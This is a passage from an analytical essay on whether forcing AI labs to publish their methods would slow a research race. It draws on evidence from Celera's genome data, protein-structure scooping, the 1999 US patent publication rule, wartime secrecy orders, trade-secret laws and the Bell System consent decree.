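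Celera was willing to sell licenses, but its restrictions still did a lot of harm, perhaps because it often negotiated only after someone had made a discovery. Suppose a diagnostic test costs 6 to develop and will earn 10. If the developer negotiates first, Celera can't demand more than 4, because the developer would walk away. If the developer has already spent the 6, it has little choice but to make a deal, and an even split of the 10 gives it only 5, a loss of 1. A developer that expects this won't develop the test.

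Since anyone could view Celera's data, the loss in follow-on research came from limits on using it. Full secrecy might have reduced that research more. A 20 to 30% loss means open data leads to roughly 25 to 43% more follow-on research. In the toy contest at the start, that gain would lower the break-even prize gap from 60 to between 42 and 48. Most of this follow-on research came from people who were not in the genome race, so the gain for competing AI labs could be quite different.

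Williams measured what happened after Celera entered the race. If the company entered because it hoped to sell data, and its entry made everyone faster, the public may have benefited overall despite the lost research. Williams suggests that someone could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its gene data. That would have rewarded the company without delaying later research, but if only the first to finish could collect such a payment, it would also give everyone a reason to race.

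### What scientists lose when a rival publishes first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a protein into crystals and scattering X-rays off them. The shapes help with drug design, but scientists can rarely patent them, so the main reward is credit. The field was very secretive because the work is slow and expensive, and a competitor can easily build on a result once it is released.

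Since the 1990s, most journals have required authors to deposit their protein structures in the public Protein Data Bank. The bank keeps each structure hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year if no paper appears. Authors therefore disclose only at the end of a project, whereas the genome labs had to disclose throughout.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used Protein Data Bank records to find unannounced races. They looked for cases where two teams had each deposited a structure of the same protein, or a very similar one, before the other's became public. Both teams had finished the work independently, so the main difference was whose structure came out first. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

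In one protein-structure race, a team in Irvine, California, deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on March 27, 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Irvine's structure became public about two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

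That result was fairly typical. On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations, which left it with 44% of the pair's total. It was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Losing also seems to have hurt careers. Scientists on the losing team received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34% fewer. Stronger teams did not reliably win, so these differences are less likely to simply reflect ability.

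Reputation also mattered. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much more likely and more damaging than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance that a rival would scoop them between submission and publication at 27%. Judging by the records, the actual chance is about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations, nearly three times the real penalty. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). People race because of the gap they expect between winning and losing, so a disclosure rule that narrowed the real gap might have little effect until they noticed.

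### Why the most important proteins get hasty work

Racing also affects the quality of the work. In Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, a scientist who has started a project must decide how long to keep improving it. More time produces a better structure, but gives a rival more time to publish first. Let Q be the quality after m months, r the monthly discount rate, and h the amount by which another month lowers her chance of winning. If the winner gets credit W and the loser gets L, their model implies that she should stop when

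$$\frac{Q'(m)}{Q(m)} = r + h\,\frac{W-L}{\text{expected credit}}.$$

The left side is the percentage improvement from another month of work. The right side is the loss from that month's delay, due to her impatience and the risk of losing the race. Gan's condition for a racing AI lab has similar terms.

The scientists' pessimism makes a large difference to how long a team should keep working. Suppose two evenly matched teams are racing, another month of work lowers a team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and r is small enough to ignore. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 79, as in the citation data, a team should keep working as long as another month improves the structure by at least 2.3%. If the team believes the loser gets only 41, the threshold rises to 8.4%.

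The model predicts that the most important proteins will get the hastiest work, because they attract the most rivals. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein was likely to earn from facts known before work began, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th (a difference of 4 percentage points), and teams finished them more than two months faster. The resulting structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, based on objective measures of how precise the data were and how well the proposed structure fit them.

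Important proteins might be harder to work with, so Hill and Stein tried to adjust for complexity, which changed the results very little. They also looked at some federally funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these teams' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of these teams' structures fell less as a protein's importance rose. Both groups put their structures in the same public database, so the difference suggests that the reward for being first is a cause of the haste.

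A survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports this. They randomly varied how competitive an imagined project seemed, and researchers in several fields expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks on the more competitive ones.

Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

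These studies show that races can continue under compulsory disclosure, but not whether they would have been worse or milder without it. Nearly everyone in the field was subject to the disclosure rule throughout the period studied. The top journals tightened their policies in 1998, a year before the data on races begin, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

### Credit and profit

A scientist gets credit for a discovery by publishing it, and gets more when others use it. A company that sells a discovery usually earns less once others can use it for free. The same disclosure rule can therefore preserve the scientist's credit while removing much of the company's income. The Irvine team's citations came after its structure became public, while Celera's subscriptions lost their value as the public data caught up.

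If AI labs had to publish every method, a reputation for being first could still attract researchers, investors and customers, so disclosure might not remove the incentive to race. Individual researchers would also have more to gain from being first, because they could put their names on discoveries that their employers now keep secret.

Even so, credit in structural biology is far from winner-take-all. If the toy contest's prize of 100 were split the way citations actually are, 56 to 44, the gap would be only 12, small enough to slow progress considerably. With the split the surveyed scientists expected, about 71 to 29, the gap would be 42. That is close to the point where disclosure stops slowing progress, if it also brings follow-on research on the scale Williams found.

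Some journals have tried to narrow the gap in reward between first and second by agreeing to consider a scooped paper for a limited time after the rival's paper appears. Editors can do this because they control a large part of the reward. No one has similar control over how AI customers and investors divide their money between the first lab and the second.

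## The American rule that patent applications be published after 18 months

Governments control one large reward for invention, the patent. In 1999 the US Congress required most applicants to disclose their inventions earlier but barely changed the reward itself. Economists have used the change to estimate how earlier disclosure affects later inventions, duplicated work and research spending.

### The patent bargain

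A patent applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The patent can be enforced even against people who independently invent the same thing. The Federal Circuit explained in *In re Forest* (2025) that the right to exclude others begins when the patent office grants the patent and normally ends 20 years after the application was filed.

A trade secret can last much longer than a patent, but it gives no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery honestly. If the first inventor has a patent, the rival needs permission to use the method, even if they know everything about it.

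### What Congress changed

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, as most other countries already did. The rule covered applications filed from November 29, 2000. Previously, the office kept applications confidential until it granted them, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000, and it never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew. A congressional report had said that American researchers could not see what their foreign competitors were working on, and so wasted money duplicating it.

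Inventors who want a patent only in the United States can opt out and keep their applications secret until grant. The U.S. Code's *Confidential status of applications; publication of patent applications* (2011) requires them to certify at filing that they have not applied, and will not apply, in a country that publishes after 18 months. If they later apply in such a country, they must tell the patent office within 45 days or risk losing the American application.

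The Act also gave inventors some compensation for early publication. Once a patent holder has the patent, it can claim a reasonable royalty from others who used the invention between publication and grant, provided the patent's final claims (the statements of what it covers) are substantially the same as the published ones. For an application that takes three and a half years, the Act therefore changed the inventor's position much less than a rule forcing AI labs to publish would change theirs:

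| | Before the Act | After the Act | AI lab that must publish, with no patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can read the method | After 3.5 years | After 1.5 years | Immediately |
| Inventor can claim royalties for earlier use | No | Yes, for use from year 1.5 to year 3.5 | No |
| Inventor can stop rivals from using it | From year 3.5 to year 20 | From year 3.5 to year 20 | Never |

### What the Nobel laureates predicted

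In September 1997, when Congress was considering an earlier bill, MIT News' *Eight MIT Nobelists protest patent legislation* reported that 24 Nobel laureates had signed a letter against it. The economists Franco Modigliani and Robert Solow organized the campaign. *An Open Letter To the U.S. Senate*, signed by the chemist Sidney Altman, Brown and colleagues, warned that the bill would hurt small inventors and "discourage the flow of new inventions".

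The laureates objected to weaker patent protection for small inventors, and in particular to "prior user rights", which would have let a company that had kept an invention secret go on using it after somebody else patented it. *Patent Nonsense* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) called these rights the heart of the bill, and quoted a patent attorney who feared that startups would lose the exclusivity that attracts investors. The bill also included 18-month publication. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) describes the letter as opposing that rule, but the laureates didn't list it among their complaints.

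So the laureates seem to have worried more about losing exclusivity than secrecy. Others feared that early publication would help large companies copy small inventors, and Congress added the opt-out in response.

### Why the start date makes a good experiment

An application filed on November 28, 2000, could stay secret until the patent was granted, while one filed the next day would normally be published after 18 months. Inventions from the weeks just before and after the change should otherwise be similar, so the publication rule is the most likely reason for any abrupt difference in how later inventors treated them.

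The comparison would fail if inventors had rushed to file their best ideas before the deadline, and a few companies did rush. Nintendo filed 33 applications in the two months around the change, 29 of them on the last day of the old rule. But *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) found that total filings stayed fairly stable and that leaving out that day did not change the results.

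A second comparison uses "twins", which are American and European applications for the same invention. Europe had published applications after 18 months since the 1970s, so the rules changed only for the American twin. Comparing the twins helps separate the effect of the American rule from that of the dot-com crash, which happened at about the same time.

### Follow-on inventions

Patents cite earlier patents that they build on or resemble, so economists use citations as a rough measure of how knowledge spreads. Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 American patents, filed from 1998 to 2003, with European patents on the same inventions. After the rule took effect, the American patents received 14.7% more citations in the ten years after disclosure, relative to the European ones. The gain was 5.7% over five years, and over three years there was a small loss.

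The average wait for an American patent's first few citations also fell, by 25 to 29%. Some of this drop was automatic, because the researchers measured the wait from the filing date and nobody can cite an application before seeing it.

American publication had an effect even though the European twin was already public. Hegde and colleagues' explanation is that inventors search mostly in their own country's records. They tested this with Japanese twins, which are harder for most American inventors to read. The wait for a first citation fell by 37% relative to the Japanese twins, compared with 20% relative to the European ones in the same kind of analysis. If this explanation is right, publishing an invention that had been completely secret should have a larger effect than the one they measured.

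Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, relied mainly on the deadline instead. They studied 160,232 inventions filed in the year before or after it, all with at least one inventor living in the United States. The rule brought publication forward by an average of 1.13 years, including for inventors who opted out. Each year of earlier publication raised citations by 11 to 19%, depending on when they started counting.

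Earlier publication most helped those already well placed to use the information. Citations from patents in very similar technical fields rose by 9.0% for each year of earlier publication, while citations from the least similar fields barely changed. Citations from patents filed through outside law firms, which specialize in searching patent records, rose about twice as much as citations from other patents. In AI, the leading lab's closest rivals would probably be best placed to use a newly published method.

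Earlier publication helped less in complex technologies, where the description of one product is spread over many patents. The gain was 9.3%, compared with 15% in simpler technologies. A modern AI model also combines many methods, so a rival might need to read many disclosures before any of them was much use.

But a citation doesn't prove that anybody learned anything. Patent examiners add many citations, and they may prefer to cite American documents once these are available. Baruffaldi and Simeth found some sign of this in inventions also filed abroad, where citations to the American documents rose substantially but citations to the foreign ones did not. Their main results held when they counted only the citations that applicants supplied, so examiners' habits are less likely to explain everything.

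### Duplicated work

Lück and colleagues looked for duplication in patent examiners' decisions. Examiners reject a claim if an earlier patent shows that it is not new or makes it obvious, and they name that patent. If publication deters inventors from repeating others' work, patents filed under the new rule should block fewer later claims.

They tried three comparisons, and duplication fell in all of them:

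| Patents compared | Blocked claims, American examiners | Blocked claims, European examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Filed only in the US, one month before and after the deadline | Down 10 to 13% | Down 5 to 10% |
| American patents and their European twins | – | Down about 7% |
| Filed only in the US, compared with those also filed abroad | Down about 4% | Down 3 to 4% |

The figure in the last row is probably too low, because the rule also affected the patents used for comparison. Lück and colleagues also looked at patents whose inventors had opted out of publication. They compared these with similar patents from before the deadline and found no significant effect, as one would expect if publication caused the drop.

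Hegde and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how much patents overlapped with those other inventors filed 19 to 36 months later. Overlap fell by 2.1% among very similar patents and rose by 12% among moderately similar ones. Inventors seem to have moved away from ideas already taken and borrowed more from neighboring fields. But the drop among the closest patents did not appear when they compared the patents' text instead of their official categories.

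These are fairly small reductions. In the toy contest at the start, disclosure removed all of the duplicated work, and progress slowed only if the prize gap fell below 60. Suppose that it removes only a tenth of the duplication, close to Lück and colleagues' estimate from American examiners. The share of wasted effort then falls from 40% to 36%, and the break-even gap is

$$G = \frac{2 \times 30}{1 - 0.36} \approx 94.$$

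If follow-on innovation stayed the same, a fall of just over 6% in the prize gap would be enough to slow progress. Disclosure therefore looks like a more promising way to slow a race than it did in the original example.

However, publishing applications after 18 months can't prevent much of the duplication in a close race. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray by two hours in the race to patent the telephone, and an application published a year and a half later would have come too late to spare either of them any work. If AI labs had to publish discoveries on the day they made them, duplication could fall far more.

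The drop in duplicated research could also be smaller than the patent data suggest. An inventor who sees a rival's published application may already have done the same research and decide not to file. Lück and colleagues acknowledge that publication might then save only the time of lawyers, inventors and examiners. They can't tell how much of the drop in rejected claims reflects a drop in duplicated research.

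### Research spending

Early publication exposes an inventor's ideas but also reveals everyone else's, so it could hurt or help the inventor. A simplified version of Hegde and colleagues' model shows how the benefit arises.

Suppose that turning an idea into a patent costs c and that the patent is worth V. There is a probability q that nobody else has filed the same idea. If somebody has, the inventor gets nothing. An inventor who finds out only after spending the money can expect qV − c. One who finds out beforehand spends it only when the idea is still free, and can expect

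$$q(V-c) = qV - c + (1-q)c.$$

The last term is the money saved by not pursuing ideas that are already taken. If V is 30, c is 10 and q is 80%, early publication raises the expected gain from 14 to 16, which makes more ideas worth pursuing. But if publication also let rivals take some of the inventor's profit, V would fall, and the net effect could be negative.

Hegde and colleagues compared companies that the rule affected to different degrees to see which effect was larger. Patents on digital communications had taken about four years to grant, while patents on artificial flowers, wigs and masks had taken 19 months, so the rule brought disclosure forward much more for a communications company. Among public companies with sales above $50 million, those whose patents came out about 16 months sooner increased their research spending by about 4% relative to less affected ones. Hegde and colleagues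 estimate that the government would have had to raise its research tax credit from 20% to at least 26% to produce the same increase.

This finding is less secure than the evidence on citations, because the companies have no twins to compare them with. The dot-com crash could have skewed the comparison, since it hit some industries much harder than others in the same years. But before the rule, research spending had followed similar trends at the companies the rule affected most and least, which makes the comparison more credible. Lück and colleagues also found no drop in research spending or patenting, though they did not study spending in the same detail.

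After the rule took effect, the number of American patent applications rose by about 12% relative to European ones. Some of the extra patents may have been minor, since patents began drawing on a narrower range of earlier work and their owners gradually became less likely to pay to renew them.

None of this supports the fear that early publication would discourage inventors in general. The effects on spending were larger in fields where technology changes quickly and where more applicants chose secrecy. AI has both features, so if AI labs could patent their methods and enforce the patents, earlier disclosure might well lead them to do more research.

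### Who chose secrecy

Opponents of the rule expected small inventors to be hurt most. The opt-out gave these inventors a way to avoid publication, but few inventors, small or large, used it. About half of successful applicants also sought patents abroad, so they could not opt out. Of those who filed only in the United States, about 15% chose secrecy (roughly 7% of all successful applicants). The share was nearly the same for small American inventors (16.9%) as for large American companies (16.4%). Of the 198 small-inventor patents in the top percentile by citations, only one had stayed secret until grant.

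One possible reason is that publication benefits an inventor who will get a patent anyway. Kadowaki and Nagaoka argue in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* (2024) that publication establishes sooner who came first. It also advertises the invention to companies that might want to license it. Hegde and colleagues cite earlier work finding that licensing before grant became about 30 percentage points more likely under the new rule.

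Inventors may also have accepted publication because it was the default. A legal scholar at Written Description (2012), a patent law blog, raised this possibility and asked whether small inventors knew they had to request secrecy on the day they filed. The application form displays the choice prominently, so ignorance is a less likely explanation, especially for valuable inventions.

It is less clear whether inventors kept their most important work secret. Patents that stayed secret until grant received fewer citations on average, which suggests they did not. But in their unmatched data, Lück and colleagues found that these patents blocked more later claims, which they took as a sign that inventors had chosen secrecy for particularly important inventions.

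The opt-out figures leave out everyone who never applied for a patent. Applicants had already agreed to disclose their inventions eventually and were choosing only when to do so. An AI lab that keeps a training method secret may have much stronger reasons than an inventor who wants two more years of confidentiality.

### What to expect if exclusivity went too

The patent rule increased spillovers and reduced duplication while leaving most of the prize in place. A rule that forced AI labs to publish without patents would take away much more. Continuing the example above, the table shows how an inventor's expected gain changes as the invention becomes less valuable to its owner:

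| Rule | Value of the invention to its owner | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Secret until grant, then a patent | 30 | 14 |
| Early publication, then a patent | 30 | 16 |
| Early publication, some profit lost to rivals | 27.5 | 14 |
| Early publication and no patent | 15 | 4 |
| Early publication and no patent, with very strong competition | 10 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, the inventor gains overall only if publication costs less than about 8% of the invention's value. If rivals can easily copy a method, losing the exclusive right to it would probably cost far more than that. The 4% rise in research spending is therefore a poor guide to what AI labs would do. Their spending seems more likely to fall, at least for research on methods. The fall might be modest, because a lab with more chips than its rivals would still profit from its own discoveries.

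Spillovers should also be larger without patents, because rivals could use a published method immediately and without a license, instead of only learning from it. Some inventors avoid reading patents because knowingly infringing one can bring heavier penalties, but AI researchers would have no such reason to ignore a rival's published work. The patent studies are therefore not enough to determine whether forced publication would slow AI down, since both the loss of incentive and the gain in spillovers would be larger than in those studies.

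The quality of disclosure might suffer too. An inventor can lose a patent by describing the invention too vaguely, so the prospect of exclusivity encourages a usable description. Without that prospect, a lab would want to reveal as little as the law allowed, and regulators would have to judge whether each description was complete.

A disclosure rule for AI would also need a delay shorter than 18 months. Open-weight models already catch up with the best closed ones within months, so most rivals would learn little from a disclosure made 18 months later.

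A government worried about lawsuits like xAI's might offer labs patents as compensation for publishing. That would make the rule fairer to them and easier to defend in court, but it would also restore much of the reward for being first. The experience since 2000 suggests that research would then speed up.

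## Wartime patent secrecy orders and stronger trade-secret laws

The 1999 publication rule made inventors disclose sooner, but American lawmakers and judges have also forbidden some inventors to disclose anything and helped companies keep secrets. If openness encourages follow-on innovation, the added secrecy should have reduced it.

### Ordering inventors to keep quiet

On July 1, 1940, Congress let the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defense. The office then stopped examining the application. The inventor could not publish the idea, apply for a patent abroad or sell anything that would reveal it. From 1941, breaking an order could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors had no right of appeal, though they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment once they had a patent.

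Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the number of secrecy orders at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications during the war. Staff from four government agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough for an order. They concentrated on technologies such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In the peak year for each of these fields, orders covered more than 60% of the applications that eventually became patents. The patent office lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

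The reviewers tended to choose important inventions, which later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy look good for follow-on innovation. Gross avoided this by using the common end date. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, then checked whether the early ones had done worse than the late ones. The orders delayed early patents much more:

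| Year of application | Extra wait for a patent because of secrecy |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years |
| 1941 | 2.3 years |
| 1942 | 1.3 years |
| 1943 | 0.8 years |
| 1944 | 0.4 years (not statistically significant) |
| 1945 | 0.2 years (not statistically significant) |

Among inventors without contracts from the main wartime research agency, secret patents from 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely than their contemporaries to ever receive a citation. This gap closed and then reversed for patents from later years. Relative to their contemporaries, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials reviewed but did not make secret showed no such pattern, so secrecy is the likely cause. Contractors' patents didn't show it either, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share inventions with military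 suppliers.

The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Inventors who filed later cited the long-secret patents about as often as the others. Gross interprets this to mean that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, because people eventually returned to the ideas but did not make up the missing work. Williams found something similar for Celera's genes. The evidence is incomplete because American patents did not list citations until 1947, so Gross could not count any follow-on patents granted before then.

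### What the orders did to the firms

Gross also compared firms by the share of their wartime applications that drew secrecy orders. A firm that received orders on all its applications in a field was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field between 1946 and 1950 than a firm with a similar prewar record that received almost none. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms reacted most strongly, while contractors showed no significant change. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped patenting. Gross doubts that this explains the result, because he would then expect large firms to have reacted more than small ones.

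He searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles to study commercial use. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in a typical catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. Du Pont may have held back its own products or been unable to license other people's.

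A wartime inventor under a secrecy order often lost the income from an invention as well as the freedom to discuss it, but an AI lab can keep a training method secret and still sell the model. In that respect, the firms' retreat is better evidence about forced publication without patents, which would also shrink the reward, than about secrecy a lab chooses. It suggests that companies abandon research they can't profit from, and that some stay away for years. But a lab that had to publish could still sell its products, so its losses would probably be smaller.

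### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

Congress continued the system in peacetime with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. An order now lasts one year unless the government renews it, and inventors can appeal. Between 2005 and 2015, the patent office issued secrecy orders on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied inventions from 1982 to 2000 that came under these orders. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents that the secret inventions built on.

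Suppose two older patents in the same field have three citations each. One inventor builds on the first and receives a secrecy order, while another builds on the second and publishes normally. If other people learn from the published invention, they should produce more work in that line, and some of it will cite the second older patent, so the first should fall behind in citations.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched 505 older patents of the first kind with 1,244 of the second, using only orders that lasted at least three years. Both groups had received the same number of citations before the orders began. While the orders were in force, the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations per patent. The researchers report this as a 41% drop, measured against the average for both groups. Measured against the comparison group alone, which averaged 3.72 citations, the drop is about 36%.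 The loss did not reverse in the five years after the secret inventions became public. Another statistical method gave smaller drops of 29 to 33%.

Orders lasting less than a year had no significant effect. We would expect this if secrecy caused the drop, because before the 1999 rule every application stayed confidential until grant anyway, usually for about two years.

The drop might also reflect inventors in sensitive fields who kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, or who received secrecy orders of their own. However, it was larger among organizations that did no research for the Defense Department, and these organizations had less reason to expect an order. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also counted patents with similar text, rather than counting citations, and again found fewer in the lines of research that secrecy had interrupted.

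The effect is much larger than the 14.7% gain in citations that Hegde and colleagues attributed to the 1999 rule. An ordinary inventor waiting for a patent can give talks, write papers and show the product to customers, but a secrecy order stops all of this. AI labs that publish nothing about a method fall between these two cases, because their employees still change jobs and rivals can still study the finished model.

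### Laws that make secrets easier to keep

American states used to leave trade secrets mostly to judges, whose rulings varied from state to state. In 1979 a national commission published a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and nearly every state eventually adopted it or something similar. Under the Act, a company no longer had to use a secret continuously in its business to get protection for it. A rival could also break the law by acquiring a secret improperly, even without using it.

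Wang (2023), in *Trade Secrets Laws and Technology Spillovers*, notes that "improper" ways of obtaining a trade secret include some otherwise legal conduct, such as photographing a competitor's unfinished factory from a plane. Rivals may still take a product apart to see how it works. Since 2016, a federal law has also let companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court.

States adopted the Act at different times, so economists can compare companies before and after their state changed its law, using companies in other states as a control group. Ivan Png scored each state's legal protection of trade secrets from 0 to 1, based on six features of its law. California's score rose from 0.22 to 0.47 in 1985, and Illinois's rose from 0 to 0.70 in 1988.

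Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that research spending rose under stronger trade-secret laws among larger companies and in high-tech industries. For an average company, the increase was 3.2% in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% in computers and office equipment, with no significant change in soaps or industrial machinery. Stronger protection makes a discovery more valuable to its owner, so the economics of the prize gap would predict some extra spending.

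*Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017), a separate study of 793 companies, found that patenting fell when states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. States might pass the Act for reasons that also affect patents, so Png used the timing of three unrelated model laws, including one on the legal definition of death, to isolate the Act's effect. States that adopted these laws early tended to adopt the Act early too, but a definition of death shouldn't change how many patents a company seeks.

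By this method, an average increase in protection led to 38.6% fewer patent applications after one year. The estimated drop shrank to 25% after three years and 6% after five, and neither was statistically significant. Without the three other laws, the first-year drop was 6.9% and also not significant, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

According to Png, the drop fades because companies can quickly switch from patents to secrecy, but take longer to bring out the extra products that better protection makes worthwhile, which then lead to some new patents. The first-year drop may not reflect any loss of invention, but it means outsiders could read about fewer inventions.

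Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* that the Act reduced patenting most for processes, which are easier to hide than products. The same is true of AI training methods.

Wang measured other companies' losses more directly, by estimating how much each company listed in the United States between 1980 and 2015 benefited from research by others working on similar technology. When those others were in states with the Act, their research had 27% less effect on the company's patenting and 51% less on its research spending. Fewer inventors also moved to the company from those states. By the end of the period, nearly every state had adopted the Act, so the later comparisons depend on a few unusual states, such as New York and Massachusetts.

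### Stopping an employee from joining a rival

Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can temporarily block an employee's move to a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead them to use the old employer's secrets. The court can do this even if the employee has not stolen anything or signed an agreement not to compete.

The best-known case began in 1994, when William Redmond, a sports drink manager at PepsiCo, accepted a job at Quaker, which sold Gatorade. Redmond had no agreement against working for a competitor, and he had promised Quaker not to reveal other people's secrets. The court still barred him from the job for about five months, reasoning that he would inevitably draw on PepsiCo's plans unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information".

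Some states accepted the doctrine after this case. Written Description (2018) notes that California and many other states have rejected it, and that the 2016 federal law leaves the choice to each state. Most of the leading American AI labs are in California, so they can't use the doctrine to stop researchers from leaving. Google DeepMind uses contracts to do this in Britain.

In *Trade secrets and innovation* (2018), Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay followed 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003. They counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to highly cited ones, and compared how this output changed in states whose courts accepted the doctrine with how it changed elsewhere. Where courts accepted it, output fell by 4 to 6% over the next two to four years. In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case took place, output fell by about 7% relative to neighboring states. Output did not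 change significantly where courts rejected the doctrine.

They also estimated a drop of about 25 percentage points for whole states, but this estimate deserves much less confidence because states that rejected the doctrine had a drop of about the same size. The estimate for those states also changed depending on which other factors the calculation included.

Companies might have patented less because their secrets were safer. To check, Contigiani and colleagues looked at industries such as chemicals, where a product contains few inventions and a company has more to lose by not patenting. New patents in those industries received about 5% fewer citations, while patents for complex products such as electronics showed no clear change. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to account for the whole decline.

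The study found no sign that inventors were combining fewer ideas from different fields. Its preferred explanation is that inventors had less reason to impress other employers. An engineer who can't easily join a competitor gains less from a brilliant patent and has less leverage when asking for a raise. In the chemicals group, inventors' patents also became useful across a wider range of fields, perhaps because inventors were trying to attract employers who did not compete with their own. AI researchers may respond to the same incentive, since labs compete for them with very high pay.

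### Why a company can gain while its field loses

Png and Wang studied different effects, which is why their findings on research spending seem to conflict. A company spends more on research when the law protects its own secrets, but it gets less out of that spending when the law protects other companies' secrets, because it has less to build on. Once nearly every state has adopted the Act, most companies experience both effects.

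A rough calculation can compare them. Suppose that stronger secrecy raises research spending by 3%, close to Png's figures, and makes other companies' research 27% less useful, as in Wang's result for patents. Let s be the share of a company's progress that depends on what it learns from others. If progress is proportional to spending, the two effects cancel when

$$1.03\,(1 - 0.27s) = 1,$$

which gives an s of about 11%. If companies owe more than that to each other, the field slows down. At 50%, it would lose about 11% of its progress. It seems likely that AI labs depend on each other's work for more than a ninth of their progress, given how many of them built on the transformer.

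The loss of spillovers therefore probably matters more to a whole field than the extra spending. But this conclusion applies to moderate changes in secrecy, which leave companies with much of their reward. Research spending also rose when the 1999 rule made inventors disclose earlier, so companies seem willing to spend under either stronger secrecy or earlier disclosure, as long as they expect to profit.

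The toy contest gives a rough idea of how much of the reward forced publication would have to remove to slow a field down. If secrecy cuts follow-on work by 36%, ending it would raise that work by more than half. If duplication also fell modestly, as in the patent studies, the break-even prize gap would drop from 94 to about 60, so disclosure would have to remove about 40% of the prize gap before progress slowed. This estimate likely overstates how much disclosure would increase follow-on work, because the 36% comes from inventions about which outsiders could learn almost nothing.

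None of these studies measured the speed of an entire field. Inventors who can't build on one idea may work on another, so gains elsewhere may partly offset a loss in one line of research. Gross found that the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. The total loss may therefore have been small, though he had no comparable fields without secrecy to test this.

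The secrecy orders kept the wartime technology hidden. New terms from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders were ending. This partly supports the critic of Plan A who wanted governments to treat AI methods like nuclear secrets. But the orders also slowed the inventors by keeping their products off the market, and keeping AI methods secret would not by itself do that.

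## Bell Labs and SEMATECH: companies that had to share research, or chose to

Secrecy orders and stronger trade-secret laws kept inventions away from people who might have built on them. In two other American cases, companies shared their work. In 1956 the government made the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, license thousands of patents for free. In 1987 the leading American chip makers agreed to do part of their research together. The Bell case is mostly evidence about what outsiders do with an invention they can use freely, and the chip makers' case is evidence about whether companies that share research cut back on it.

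### The 1956 settlement

Bell's parent company, AT&T, owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which relied on inventions from AT&T's research subsidiary, Bell Labs. In January 1949 the government sued to split off Western Electric, charging that Bell had shut competitors out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license patents. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against breaking up the company. The case ended in January 1956 with a much milder settlement.

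Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents, without royalties, to almost anyone who applied. It also had to license later patents but could charge reasonable royalties on them. The settlement barred Bell from every business except telecommunications. Because of Bell's war work and its broad interest in basic science, about 58% of the patents were mainly useful in other industries, so Bell would never compete with most of the companies that might use them.

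Patents are public documents, so the settlement exposed few secrets. It mainly took away Bell's right to exclude others from using its patented inventions. The 1999 publication rule made inventions public sooner but left patent holders' exclusive rights in place.

### What outsiders did with the patents

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found a lasting increase in innovation after the settlement, but only outside telecommunications. The paper measured follow-on innovation by counting citations from later patents, which had to cite any Bell patent they built on, even if that patent was free to use.

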